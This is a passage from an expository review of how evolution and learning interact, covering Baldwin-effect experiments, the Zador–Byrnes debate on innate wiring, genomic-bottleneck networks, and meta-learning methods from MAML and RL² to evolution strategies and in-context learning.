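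The Baldwinian cheetahs' learning rates rose to between 0.005 and 0.01, whereas the Lamarckian cheetahs' rates fell to 0.00001. The Baldwinian cheetahs evolved an innate bias that made the right behaviour easy to learn. The forwards-and-backwards comparison rests on only five evolutionary runs, so the ranking is less certain than the explanation for it.

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures with jointed limbs. Each run began with 576 creatures and trained about 4,000 over roughly 10 generations. Each creature started with a random controller and had 5 million steps to learn to move. Only the body passed to the next generation, and selection depended only on performance at the end of learning.

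Within 10 generations, the average time that successful lineages needed to learn to reach a fixed score halved. Gupta and colleagues call this a strong form of the Baldwin effect, because they hadn't selected for learning speed. Later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control and so improved both their final scores and their learning speed. Part of the speed-up may simply come from the higher final scores, since a body that ends with a higher score tends to reach a fixed score sooner even if its learning curve has the same shape.

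No behaviour became innate in these creatures, because their genomes could not encode it. Evolution instead selected for bodies that learned easily, and this seems to have depended on how hard the environment was. Gupta and colleagues trained new controllers for the best bodies on eight new tasks. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground beat those from flat ground on seven tasks, and on all eight when learning time was cut to a fifth. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) likewise found that the improvement robots made through learning grew over the generations, whereas it would have shrunk if instinct had been replacing learning.

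### Selecting only for the ability to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, more sharply separated the ability to learn from good behaviour at birth. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent and then scored it. The three best networks became parents, and their offspring inherited their pre-training weights with small random changes.

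In the first task, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm without lifetime learning both reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations, networks from the combined method kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, compared with 6.9 for an untrained network, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the combined-method networks chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

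The second task was to learn facts about living things, for example that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations the networks were still no better at birth. But when Midler and Vazquez trained them for longer, the evolved networks reached the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for unevolved networks.

These results are compatible because the networks were scored after learning, so one that performs badly at birth but is close to a good solution outscores one that performs tolerably and can't improve. The set-up also had no penalty for early failure (*s* in the model above). In Fernando and colleagues' cheetah tasks, the score was the total reward over whole episodes, so a slow start lowered it. A newborn animal that performs badly may die before it can learn to do better.

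eLife published this study with its reviewers' comments, and its editors called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with a network that repeatedly trains for a few steps and then receives random changes, to find out how much selection contributes. Another pointed out that the result probably depends heavily on the settings. During evolution each network had 100 passes through the data, short of the 148 it eventually needed, so a somewhat longer life might have produced networks that solved the task. This reviewer also considered the method a rediscovery of earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues.

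Evolving the tenfold speed-up took far more computation than it saved any one learner. If each generation contained 100 networks, as in the study's ordinary genetic algorithm, evolution used about 40 million passes through the data to save each later learner about 1,450. About 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the savings matched the computation used. A species can have enough descendants to make up for this, but an engineer who needs one trained network would use far more computation than they saved.

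Most importantly, the networks were tested on the same task they had evolved on. They could have learned it faster because their starting weights already held part of the answer in a form that didn't affect behaviour. One reviewer suspected something similar: that evolution had pushed the network's internal representations of all the items apart, making the task easier for gradient descent to learn. Mery and Kawecki's flies are much better evidence of a general ability to learn, because they did better with odours and a kind of punishment that played no part in their selection.

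## Does the genome specify a finished brain or a way of learning?

Mery and Kawecki's flies inherited a better ability to learn, while a young spider inherits the ability to hunt. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagree about which kind of inheritance matters more. Zador thinks evolution has compressed most of what animals can do into rules for wiring their brains, and learning fills in the rest. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain is useless until it learns, and the genome supplies the means of learning.

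### Zador's case for innate wiring

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, concludes that much of animals' behaviour must be in place at birth, because young animals have so little data to learn from. One artificial network was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to collect that many. Many animals have much less time. A colt walks within hours, and a squirrel jumps between trees within months. Some researchers infer that animals have a very powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience, but Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation.

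Burrowing in deer mice is one of Zador's best examples. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The fostering rules out teaching as the source of the difference, but the mice may still learn through practice. A mouse might inherit only a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and learn to dig it by trial and error.

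Natural selection also gives a reason to expect innate skill. In Zador's example, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth outcompetes one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, unless learning takes the second to a higher adult level. Genes can't record details such as where the local fruit trees are, so Zador expects learning to build on inherited structure. Rats, for example, inherit the tendency to map their surroundings but learn each map. When pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, immediately begin to map the space.

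The inherited structure has to fit in the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full list of their connections takes fewer than 100,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to list all the connections in a human brain, so it can hold only general rules for wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A small set of rules can't store every detail of past environments, so it may favour wiring that works in many situations. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, as evidence that ours could have evolved to be larger. This is weak support, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences, so their size is a poor guide to how many instructions they hold.

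On this view, training an artificial network from random weights has to supply both what an animal inherits through evolution and what it learns during its life. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning."

### Byrnes's case for learning from scratch

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes proposes that at birth its signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It produces reflexes and generates the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly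 to one that makes the animal run.

Even a brain that learns from scratch needs the genome to provide its learning rules, the rules for acting on what it has learned, the large-scale layout of connections, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes uses a "genome = code" comparison to argue about how people will build advanced AI. The genome corresponds to the code that an engineer writes to train a game-playing program, evolution to the engineer, a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program.

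The genome also encodes drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's theory, explains that evolution couldn't simply reward survival and reproduction because those rewards would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Food, warmth and play are rewarding instead. The learning subsystems of squirrels and humans have much the same structure, but their steering subsystems reward different things, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other.

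A behaviour can therefore be typical of a whole species and still be learned. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a sense of what a good song sounds like but no idea how to sing one. Trial and error would lead every such bird to the same song. Real songbirds learn in a similar way, except that they first have to memorise a song from an older bird. They then practise thousands of times while dopamine neurons signal how well each note matches the remembered song.

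Several lines of evidence support Byrnes, none of them decisive:

- **Uniform cortex.** Areas that handle vision, language and planning have broadly similar structure. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this. Zador cites the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex as a sign that evolution found a generic circuit, but a generic circuit also has to learn what is specific to sight or sound.
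- **Random connections.** The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, which mix incoming signals. If the exact mixture is random, the cells that receive it can't use it without learning. Byrnes notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the connections of comparable cells, but only infers that the same is true of vertebrates.
- **Newborn movement.** Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control an infant's movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Other evidence from infants is hard to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.
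- **Cell types.** Asterisk describes a 2023 study of the mouse brain, in which a disproportionate number of distinct cell types came from the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Detailed innate instructions in those regions would produce this pattern, but cell variety is only an indirect measure of them.

Byrnes says his largest source of confidence is having spent years explaining facts about the brain on this assumption without reaching a dead end. That is less persuasive to outsiders, because a flexible theory can avoid dead ends even if it is wrong.

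Part of the dispute arises because Zador and Byrnes count different things. Zador counts behaviours across the animal kingdom, including insects that live for weeks, and calls humans an outlier. Byrnes counts brain tissue, mostly in humans. Both counts could be right if a newborn mouse's brainstem produced nearly all its behaviour before its cortex had learned anything. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ. They still disagree about whether the cortex contains useful wiring for particular tasks before it has had any experience.

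### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Zador's position requires that a small set of rules can build a large network that works immediately. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A large "p-network" (for phenotype) performs the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) generates its weights.

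Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of 0s and 1s, which stands for the molecules on the surface of a real neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them:

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = g(b_i, b_j)$$

Here *b* is a neuron's label and *ŵ* is the generated weight. Running the g-network once for every pair of neurons fills in all the p-network's weights. For the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits, each label is 10 digits long, so the g-network has 20 inputs. The most accurate g-network for this task has 1,973 parameters and generates a p-network with 636,010.

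The aim is to find a g-network *G* that makes the following quantity small:

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

*E*₀ is the p-network's error before it has had any training of its own, *H* is the amount of information in the g-network, and γ sets how much size counts against it. In practice Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size of the g-network and reduced the error as far as they could. They trained the two networks in turns:

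1. Start the p-network with random weights and train it briefly on the task by gradient descent. For the digits, this meant 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights as closely as it can. It is too small to copy them exactly.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation.
4. Repeat, for 500 rounds in all.

Brief training moves the p-network's weights towards a good solution, and copying pulls them back to values that a small network can describe. After many rounds, the p-network settles on weights that meet both constraints.

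A nine-layer p-network built by an untrained g-network gave no usable gradient. Shuvaev and colleagues solved this by blending the trained and generated weights in step 3. The share of trained weights in round *n* was *e*^(−*n*/20), so it started near 100% and fell below 1% by round 100.

### Performance before and after training

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the generated networks on images held out from training. A random network gets 10% right on both tasks.

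| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct when fully trained without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The generated networks start far above chance, but their accuracy percentages make them look closer to the trained networks than they are. On digits, the network compressed 322-fold makes about three times as many mistakes as the trained one, and on photographs the network compressed 92-fold makes more than twice as many. Shuffling the digit network's generated weights reduced its accuracy to chance, so the g-network had captured a specific arrangement of weights, not just a suitable range of values.

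Compression went further in the video game BeamRider, where a p-network with 3.3 million parameters initially played almost as well as a trained one after roughly 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the p-network had only 6,092 parameters, and a network compressed 4.9-fold began close to its final score.

On photographs, the compressed networks started with higher scores than a random network but didn't learn any faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted the learning curves to start at the same score, the curves matched. Midler and Vazquez found the reverse, probably because their outer loop scored networks after some learning, while the genomic bottleneck algorithm looks for weights that work before any learning.

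### Why transfer worked for some tasks

Zador predicted that a bottleneck would keep what is general and discard what is specific. If he is right, a compressed network should also be a good starting point for a new task.

A network generated by the digit-trained g-network learned to recognise items of clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is so simple that a network can do it without learning anything general about images.

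The photograph network did better when the new task was to read house numbers in street photographs. Starting from all its generated weights reduced training from about 20 passes through the data to about one. Copying every weight from an uncompressed network worked equally well, but required 92 times as many numbers. The compressed version worked better than the ordinary copy when Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the earliest layers, which detect simple visual features. With only the first layer transferred, it reached 50% correct in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Transferring only the last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, made learning slower than starting from scratch.

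In the HalfCheetah task, uncompressed networks often found odd ways to move, such as sliding on the chin, while compressed ones ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first. The compressed networks recovered within several hundred attempts, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because they first had to unlearn these odd gaits.

The conclusion that compression helps transfer on complex problems but not on simple ones therefore rests on one simple pair of tasks and two complex pairs. These pairs differed in the networks used as well as in difficulty. The digit network had two layers, with every neuron in one connected to every neuron in the next, while the photograph network had nine layers that reused the same small filters across the image. A two-layer network may have no early layers general enough to be worth passing on, whatever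 its task.

### From these networks to real genomes

The experiments show that a short description can generate a large network that works without further training. Several differences between the experiments and biology make it harder to conclude that genomes do the same.

Compression ranged from about 5-fold to 3,500-fold, far below the 600,000-fold gap for a human brain. The ratio also depends on how oversized the p-network was. A classifier with no hidden layer and only 7,850 parameters gets about 92% of the same digits right, so most of the p-network's 636,010 parameters were unnecessary to begin with. Shuvaev and colleagues support extrapolating to larger networks by pointing out that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, since doubling the neurons adds one binary digit to each label. But a g-network just large enough to tell the neurons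 apart may be too small to wire them usefully.

A genome would need less information to specify a brain's connections if the brain repeated similar structures. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of one module and used a second network, the g-network, to generate the connections between the copies. The networks had to determine whether the last *N* digits of a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. As *N* grew, the number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant, whereas with direct training it rose in proportion to *N*. A cortex made of similar modules might be compressible in the same way.

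A g-network only sets connection strengths, and the photograph network needed 18 g-networks. People chose the number of layers, decided how to reuse filters and supplied the neurons' labels. A real genome has to produce the neurons, give them the right surface molecules and put them in the right places, as well as build the rest of the body. Many genes also act in several tissues, so a mutation that improves the wiring may damage other tissues.

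In step 2, the g-network receives the results of learning directly, which no real genome can do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution helped by the Baldwin effect. That argument is optimistic, because the Baldwin effect depends on conditions such as Mayley's requirement that small changes in behaviour correspond to small changes in the genome. The algorithm therefore shows that compact rules exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

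Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, used evolution instead of gradients to optimize the generator, a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age and returns the strength of their connection. Selection depended only on how well a simulated animal followed moving stripes or swam towards a light. Generators evolved at a single age usually failed at other ages, but those scored at three ages generally worked throughout development, even though the number of neurons between the senses and the muscles grew from 20 to 296 in one version. Selection can thus find compact wiring rules without help from learning, at least for small brains and simple behaviour.

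Experiments with the algorithm tested only wiring, so they also leave the dispute between Zador and Byrnes open. Every p-network learned by gradient descent, a rule that people wrote. A short learning rule would fit through the bottleneck as easily as a short wiring rule, and *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck idea to rules for changing connections. Shuvaev and colleagues list evolving the two kinds of rule together as a possible extension. The review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as holding both innate knowledge and the mechanisms of lifelong learning.

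### Observations that would favour each position

The most direct test is to silence the cortex of a newborn animal that has had almost no chance to practise. If an untaught skill disappears, the cortex contained useful wiring at birth, as Zador's view would allow and Byrnes's would not. If the skill survives, it comes from the brainstem or another steering region. Monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer faces when they first see them, but this preference could come from the cortex or from the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem that also responds to faces.

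The deer mice could provide another test. If the genes that distinguish two species act on circuits that control digging movements, the mice inherit the skill. If the genes instead act on circuits that make some tunnels more rewarding than others, the mice inherit a goal and learn the skill. That result would be a clear example for Byrnes's account, in a behaviour that Zador chose.

Maps of brain wiring could also help, but they would have to come from newborns. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) searches for a compact description of the wiring in a mapped piece of mouse visual cortex. Finding one would not settle the question, because learning from an orderly world also produces orderly wiring. Comparing genetically identical animals at birth would be more informative. If their cortex shared the same detailed pattern of connections, that would favour Zador's view.

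Differences in wiring between newborn brains would be hard to interpret. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that random events in development and gene activity make wiring unpredictable from the genome alone. Byrnes takes such randomness as a sign that the affected regions have to learn from scratch. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a version of the genomic bottleneck in which the g-network specifies only the probabilities of different weights, and networks sampled from those probabilities still perform well without training. Two newborn brains could therefore differ in every connection and still have the same innate skills.

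## How is a machine trained to learn?

A genome can pass on useful wiring, a good rule for changing the wiring, or both. Engineers similarly choose what the outer loop of an artificial system adjusts. It can set a network's starting weights or the rules by which its connections change. It can also produce a network that learns new tasks while its weights stay fixed, and the brain does something similar over minutes.

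### Choosing the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known way to choose starting weights, which researchers call MAML. Here φ is the set of starting weights, and learning on task *i* takes one or a few gradient steps:

$$\theta_i = \varphi - \eta \nabla L_i(\varphi), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta\, \nabla_\varphi \sum_i L_i(\theta_i)$$

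The inner loop starts at φ, learns from a handful of examples and ends at θ*ᵢ*. The outer loop measures error only after this learning, by testing θ*ᵢ* on fresh examples from the same task. It then moves φ to reduce that error, using its own step size β.

A small example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the error on a task is ½*a*(θ − *c*)², where *c* is the right answer. One task has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, the other has *a* = 4 and *c* = 1, and the learner takes one step with η = 0.2. The starting point with the lowest average error before learning is 0.8, close to the answer of the steep task. The starting point with the lowest average error after the step is 0.2. One step covers 80% of the distance to the answer on the steep task but only 20% on the other, so the start should favour the task that learning corrects slowly. A learner that starts at 0.2 has an average error of 0.65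 before learning and 0.03 after one step, while one that starts at 0.8 goes from 0.20 to 0.10. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks, which were no better than untrained ones at birth but learned much faster, may owe something to the same effect.

Computing the outer gradient in MAML requires differentiating the inner step, which already contains a gradient. This adds second derivatives, which measure how the inner step would change if φ changed. Ignoring them saves computation, but in the example it would put the starting point at 0.5.

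MAML works when one starting point lies within a few steps of a good solution to every task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a strong assumption for networks with many weights. They cite tests in which a simulated cheetah had to run at a different speed in each task. MAML scored about −150, while agents with a memory scored around −25 from their first episode (higher is better). They also cite evidence that the early layers of a MAML network barely change during learning, so its advantage may come more from generally useful features than from an ability to adapt quickly.

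### Learning with fixed weights

A recurrent network receives its own activity as part of its next input, so it can carry information forward without changing any weight. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used such a network to build an agent whose weights encode a way of learning. At every step the agent receives its observation, its last action and the reward that followed. It spends several episodes in one environment, keeping its activity between episodes and resetting it only when the environment changes. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights by trial and error to increase the total reward over all the episodes in an environment. To score well, an agent has to explore early and use what it finds later.

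Duan and colleagues tested the agent on rows of slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 10 pulls on 5 machines, it collected 6.7 rewards on average, as many as the best hand-designed algorithm. With 500 pulls on 50 machines, it collected 439. Random choice collected 250, and the Gittins index, a method that is provably optimal for a closely related problem, collected 464. They then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index itself. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

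Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues independently arrived at the same design in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They trained a recurrent network with 48 units on 20,000 pairs of slot machines, with 100 pulls on each pair, and then froze its weights. On new pairs it beat two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but did worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance, so it depended on feedback from each new pair. These results are averages of the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would probably do worse.

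The network may not be learning in the full sense. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes that its activity only tracks a belief about which of the familiar tasks it faces. To test this, the paper compares an RL² agent with an agent that has no means of running a learning algorithm. Both searched for a goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second, and their final performance was similar. The distinction between learning and tracking a belief is small for slot machines, since an ideal learner also does little more than update its beliefs about the payout rates. It matters more for tasks outside the training family, which match none of the familiar tasks.

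Animals seem to learn in both ways. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which the rewarded choice switched from time to time. Improvement across sessions relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while learning within a session relied on that region's ongoing activity. If RL² is a model of this, its slow outer loop corresponds to synaptic change over an animal's lifetime, and no part of it corresponds to evolution.

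### Choosing the rules for changing connections

In a model of evolution, the outer loop should set how synapses change. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, divided each connection into a fixed part and a part that experience alters:

$$\text{strength}_{ij}(t) = w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij} H_{ij}(t)$$
$$H_{ij}(t+1) = (1-\eta)\,H_{ij}(t) + \eta\, x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t)$$

Here *x* is a neuron's activity, and *H* is a running average that grows when the sending neuron's activity precedes similar activity in the receiving one. This follows Hebb's rule, an old idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. *H* starts at zero in every life. The outer loop uses gradient descent to set a single rate η for the whole network, and a fixed weight *w* and plasticity α for each connection, which never learns if its α is 0.

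One test used a network with 1,001 neurons and about two million adjustable numbers. In each life the network saw five new patterns of 1,000 bits, then received one of them with half its bits erased and had to restore it. After about 200 lives it got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. Networks without plasticity couldn't solve this version, so Miconi and colleagues made a smaller one with two patterns of 50 bits. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information, needed 2,050 neurons and about 500,000 lives to solve it imperfectly. A plastic network with 51 neurons solved it in 2,000 lives.

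That 250-fold difference comes from a task well suited to plastic connections, as Miconi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists and neuroscientists had known since the 1980s that hand-designed Hebbian networks can restore damaged patterns. Still, the result shows one general advantage of plastic connections. A network with *N* neurons can store what it learns in up to *N*² connections, but in only *N* activities.

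### Evolution, lifetime and episode in one system

RL² learns through activity and differentiable plasticity through connections, while brains do both. Miconi's 2023 system, the 70-neuron network from the first section, combines them and puts evolution outside both:

| Loop | Repeats over | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Lifetimes | Innate weights and plasticity coefficients |
| Lifetime | 400 trials of one task | Connection strengths |
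| Episode | 50 time steps in a trial | The neurons' activity |

In the lifetime loop, a neuron occasionally receives a small random nudge. Each connection keeps a fading record of the nudge multiplied by the input that arrived at the same time, and the reward at the end of the trial turns this record into a lasting change. If a nudge led to a better answer, the connections involved shift to make that answer more likely next time. The record fades over about a second, the length of one trial, so the reward can still act on what happened earlier in the trial.

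Miconi tested whether the system needs every loop. Without plasticity, evolved networks failed on both the training tasks and a new one, even with twice as many neurons. Those networks had to hold both the task's rule and the current trial's signals in their activity, as in RL². Lack of storage does not fully explain the failure, because a network with plasticity among only 10 neurons, which had about as much room for new information as the larger non-plastic one, still learned new tasks, though less reliably.

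Evolution was also necessary. Miconi ran an unevolved network through 1,000 tasks in a row and let it keep everything it had learned. It performed poorly on those tasks and at chance on the new one. The network had all the components needed for learning, but evolution had not tuned them to work together.

Miconi kept both the task of reporting whether two signals matched and the task of reporting whether they differed out of evolution, since a network that had evolved to do the second could have done the first by reversing its answer. The matching task is equivalent to a simplified version of an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys learned to find food under one of two objects. The matching task was the hardest in the set, and networks learned other withheld tasks more easily.

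How much the networks learned during life is less clear. In one evolved network, the innate weights ranged from −1.60 to 1.77, while the quantities that learning altered stayed between −0.11 and 0.11. After evolution, the network's activity showed whether the two signals matched, and a lifetime of practice mainly made this match signal steadier around the time of the answer. Evolution may therefore have produced most of the computation, while learning connected it to the right response. Miconi concedes that such simple tasks arguably demonstrate "learning to memorize" more than learning to learn. Each network also learns only one task in its lifetime, whereas an animal carries knowledge from one task to the next.

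### Differentiating through a lifetime

Miconi used evolution in the outer loop because a life lasts 20,000 steps, and sending gradients back through all of them seemed infeasible.

When an outer loop uses gradients, it must record a run of inner-loop steps, called an unroll, and differentiate through it from the last step back to the first. This calculation shows how each part of φ affected the final error. The computer normally has to store the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the run.

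Long unrolls also make the gradient unstable. In the first section's example, the error was ½*a*θ² and the learner started at θ = 1. After *K* steps with learning rate η, the derivative of the error with respect to η is

$$-K a^2 (1-\eta a)^{2K-1}.$$

With η = 17/65, the value from the two-task example, the derivative on the steep task (*a* = 10) is about 160 after one step and 9 million after ten. On the gentle task (*a* = 1), it shrinks from 0.74 to 0.03 between the first step and the tenth. If the outer loop trains on both tasks, the steep task's derivative far outweighs the gentle one's.

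In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived the general version, in which the gradient contains a product with one factor for every inner step. If the factors tend to exceed 1 in size, the product grows exponentially. They also trained a small network for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. The runs began almost identically but produced very different networks. When a 1% change in φ alters the outcome that much, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the outcome a short distance away.

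### Short unrolls and their bias

The usual remedy is truncation, which cuts the run into short pieces and differentiates through one piece at a time. This keeps memory use small and makes the gradient less likely to explode. But the outer loop then evaluates each φ by its results within a piece, which biases the selection of φ.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explained the bias with a model in which the learner sees noisy gradients. Suppose the error has a steep direction and a shallow one:

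- In the steep direction (*a* = 1), the learner is already at the right answer, but noise with a variance of 1 keeps knocking it away.
- In the shallow direction (*a* = 0.01), there is no noise, but the learner is 10 units from the answer, which adds 0.5 to the error.

A larger learning rate makes faster progress in the shallow direction but adds more noise in the steep one. When the outer loop optimizes over one step, the best fixed learning rate is 0.01. When it optimizes over 1,000 steps, the best rate is about 0.175. The rate of 0.01 is slightly better at first, but after 1,000 steps it leaves an error of 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the rate of 0.175.

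Real networks have steep and shallow directions and noisy gradients, so they should show the same bias. Wu and colleagues found that an outer loop looking 100 steps ahead chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. Metz and colleagues started the outer loop close to the best learning rate for a small network that trained for 10,000 steps. With very short pieces, the outer loop lowered the rate and worsened the result, but with pieces of 1,000 steps or more, it raised the rate and improved the result.

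Short horizons do no harm when the inner loop is also short in use. MAML's inner loop takes only a few steps in both meta-training and use, so the outer loop optimizes all of it. Problems arise when the aim is to improve long training runs, as with learned optimizers, which are small networks that replace a hand-written rule for updating weights.

Better software can lengthen the unroll. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) used a symmetry in the second derivatives that standard programs do not exploit. They computed the same quantities in a different order, which avoids storing the intermediate results of the inner gradient. This cut the calculation's memory use by up to 95% and its running time by up to 25%. Computation still grows in proportion to the number of inner steps, and Kemaev and colleagues describe using such methods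 on networks with billions of parameters as an open question.

### Learning from scores alone

An evolution strategy needs no derivative of the inner loop. It adds random noise ε to φ, runs the inner loop, and records the error. After *N* such runs it estimates

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i\, L(\varphi+\varepsilon_i),$$

where σ is the size of the noise. Changes that led to high error get more weight, and φ moves away from them. Researchers usually test each change together with its exact opposite, which removes much of the randomness. Miconi's 500 mutated copies per generation work this way.

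Averaging over noisy copies smooths the cliffs in the outer loop's error. In Metz and colleagues' training runs, the noise in the evolution-strategy estimate stayed constant. The noise in the estimate from differentiating through the unroll started about five orders of magnitude below that and ended about twenty above it. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time.

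Every copy has to complete a whole lifetime before φ can be updated once, and truncating the lifetimes brings back the short-horizon bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces a method that updates φ after each piece of a lifetime and avoids this bias. Each copy continues from where its last piece ended and keeps a running total of all the noise it has received. The method multiplies the error in each piece by that total, so the updates account for the effect of early changes to φ on much later errors.

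Vicol and colleagues give formulas for the cost of each method. For a life of 20,000 steps like Miconi's, with pieces of 100 steps and 500 copies, they imply the following costs for each update of φ:

| Method | Steps computed | Network states in memory | Short-horizon bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full differentiation | 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward | 20,000 | No |
| Truncated differentiation | 100 forward and 100 backward | 100 | Yes |
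| Evolution strategy | 10 million forward | 500 | No |
| Truncated evolution strategy | 50,000 forward | 500 | Yes |
| Persistent evolution strategy | 50,000 forward | 500, plus 500 noise totals | No |

The persistent method still computes 10 million steps over a full set of lives, but it updates φ 200 times instead of once. Vicol and colleagues tested it on a problem in which short pieces give a gradient with the wrong sign. Truncated differentiation failed with pieces of 1 or 10 steps, while the persistent method, with 1,000 copies, nearly matched an exact calculation. With pieces of 4 steps out of 1,000, it also trained learned optimizers to a lower error than a truncated evolution strategy did.

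The method has drawbacks. When Vicol and colleagues cut a sequence into more and more pieces, the noise in the estimate first fell and then rose steadily. Also, because φ changes during each copy's lifetime, the copy's current state depends partly on an outdated φ.

Miconi tuned a network of 70 neurons over 1,000 generations, which took 10 billion steps in total. A life ten times as long would take ten times the computation per generation and still yield only one score per copy. So the longer a learner lives, the harder it is to improve with an outer loop.

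### In-context learning in language models

Language models acquired the ability to learn within a task, although nobody built an outer loop for that purpose. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text (a token) across an enormous collection of documents, and then stop changing their weights. If a user writes a few examples of a new task and then a question, the model often answers correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) emphasises that it requires no change to the weights. The model holds what it gains from the examples only in its activity, and loses it when the text is removed.

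Prediction can serve as an outer loop because every document resembles a small task. A list of French words with their English translations follows a rule, and a model that works out the rule from the first lines will predict the later ones better. Gradient descent therefore favors weights that pick up rules quickly. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports the same ability in models trained to predict genetic sequences, so it doesn't depend on human language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the ability first appeared in models with around 100 billion parameters, but methods have improved and much smaller models now have it.

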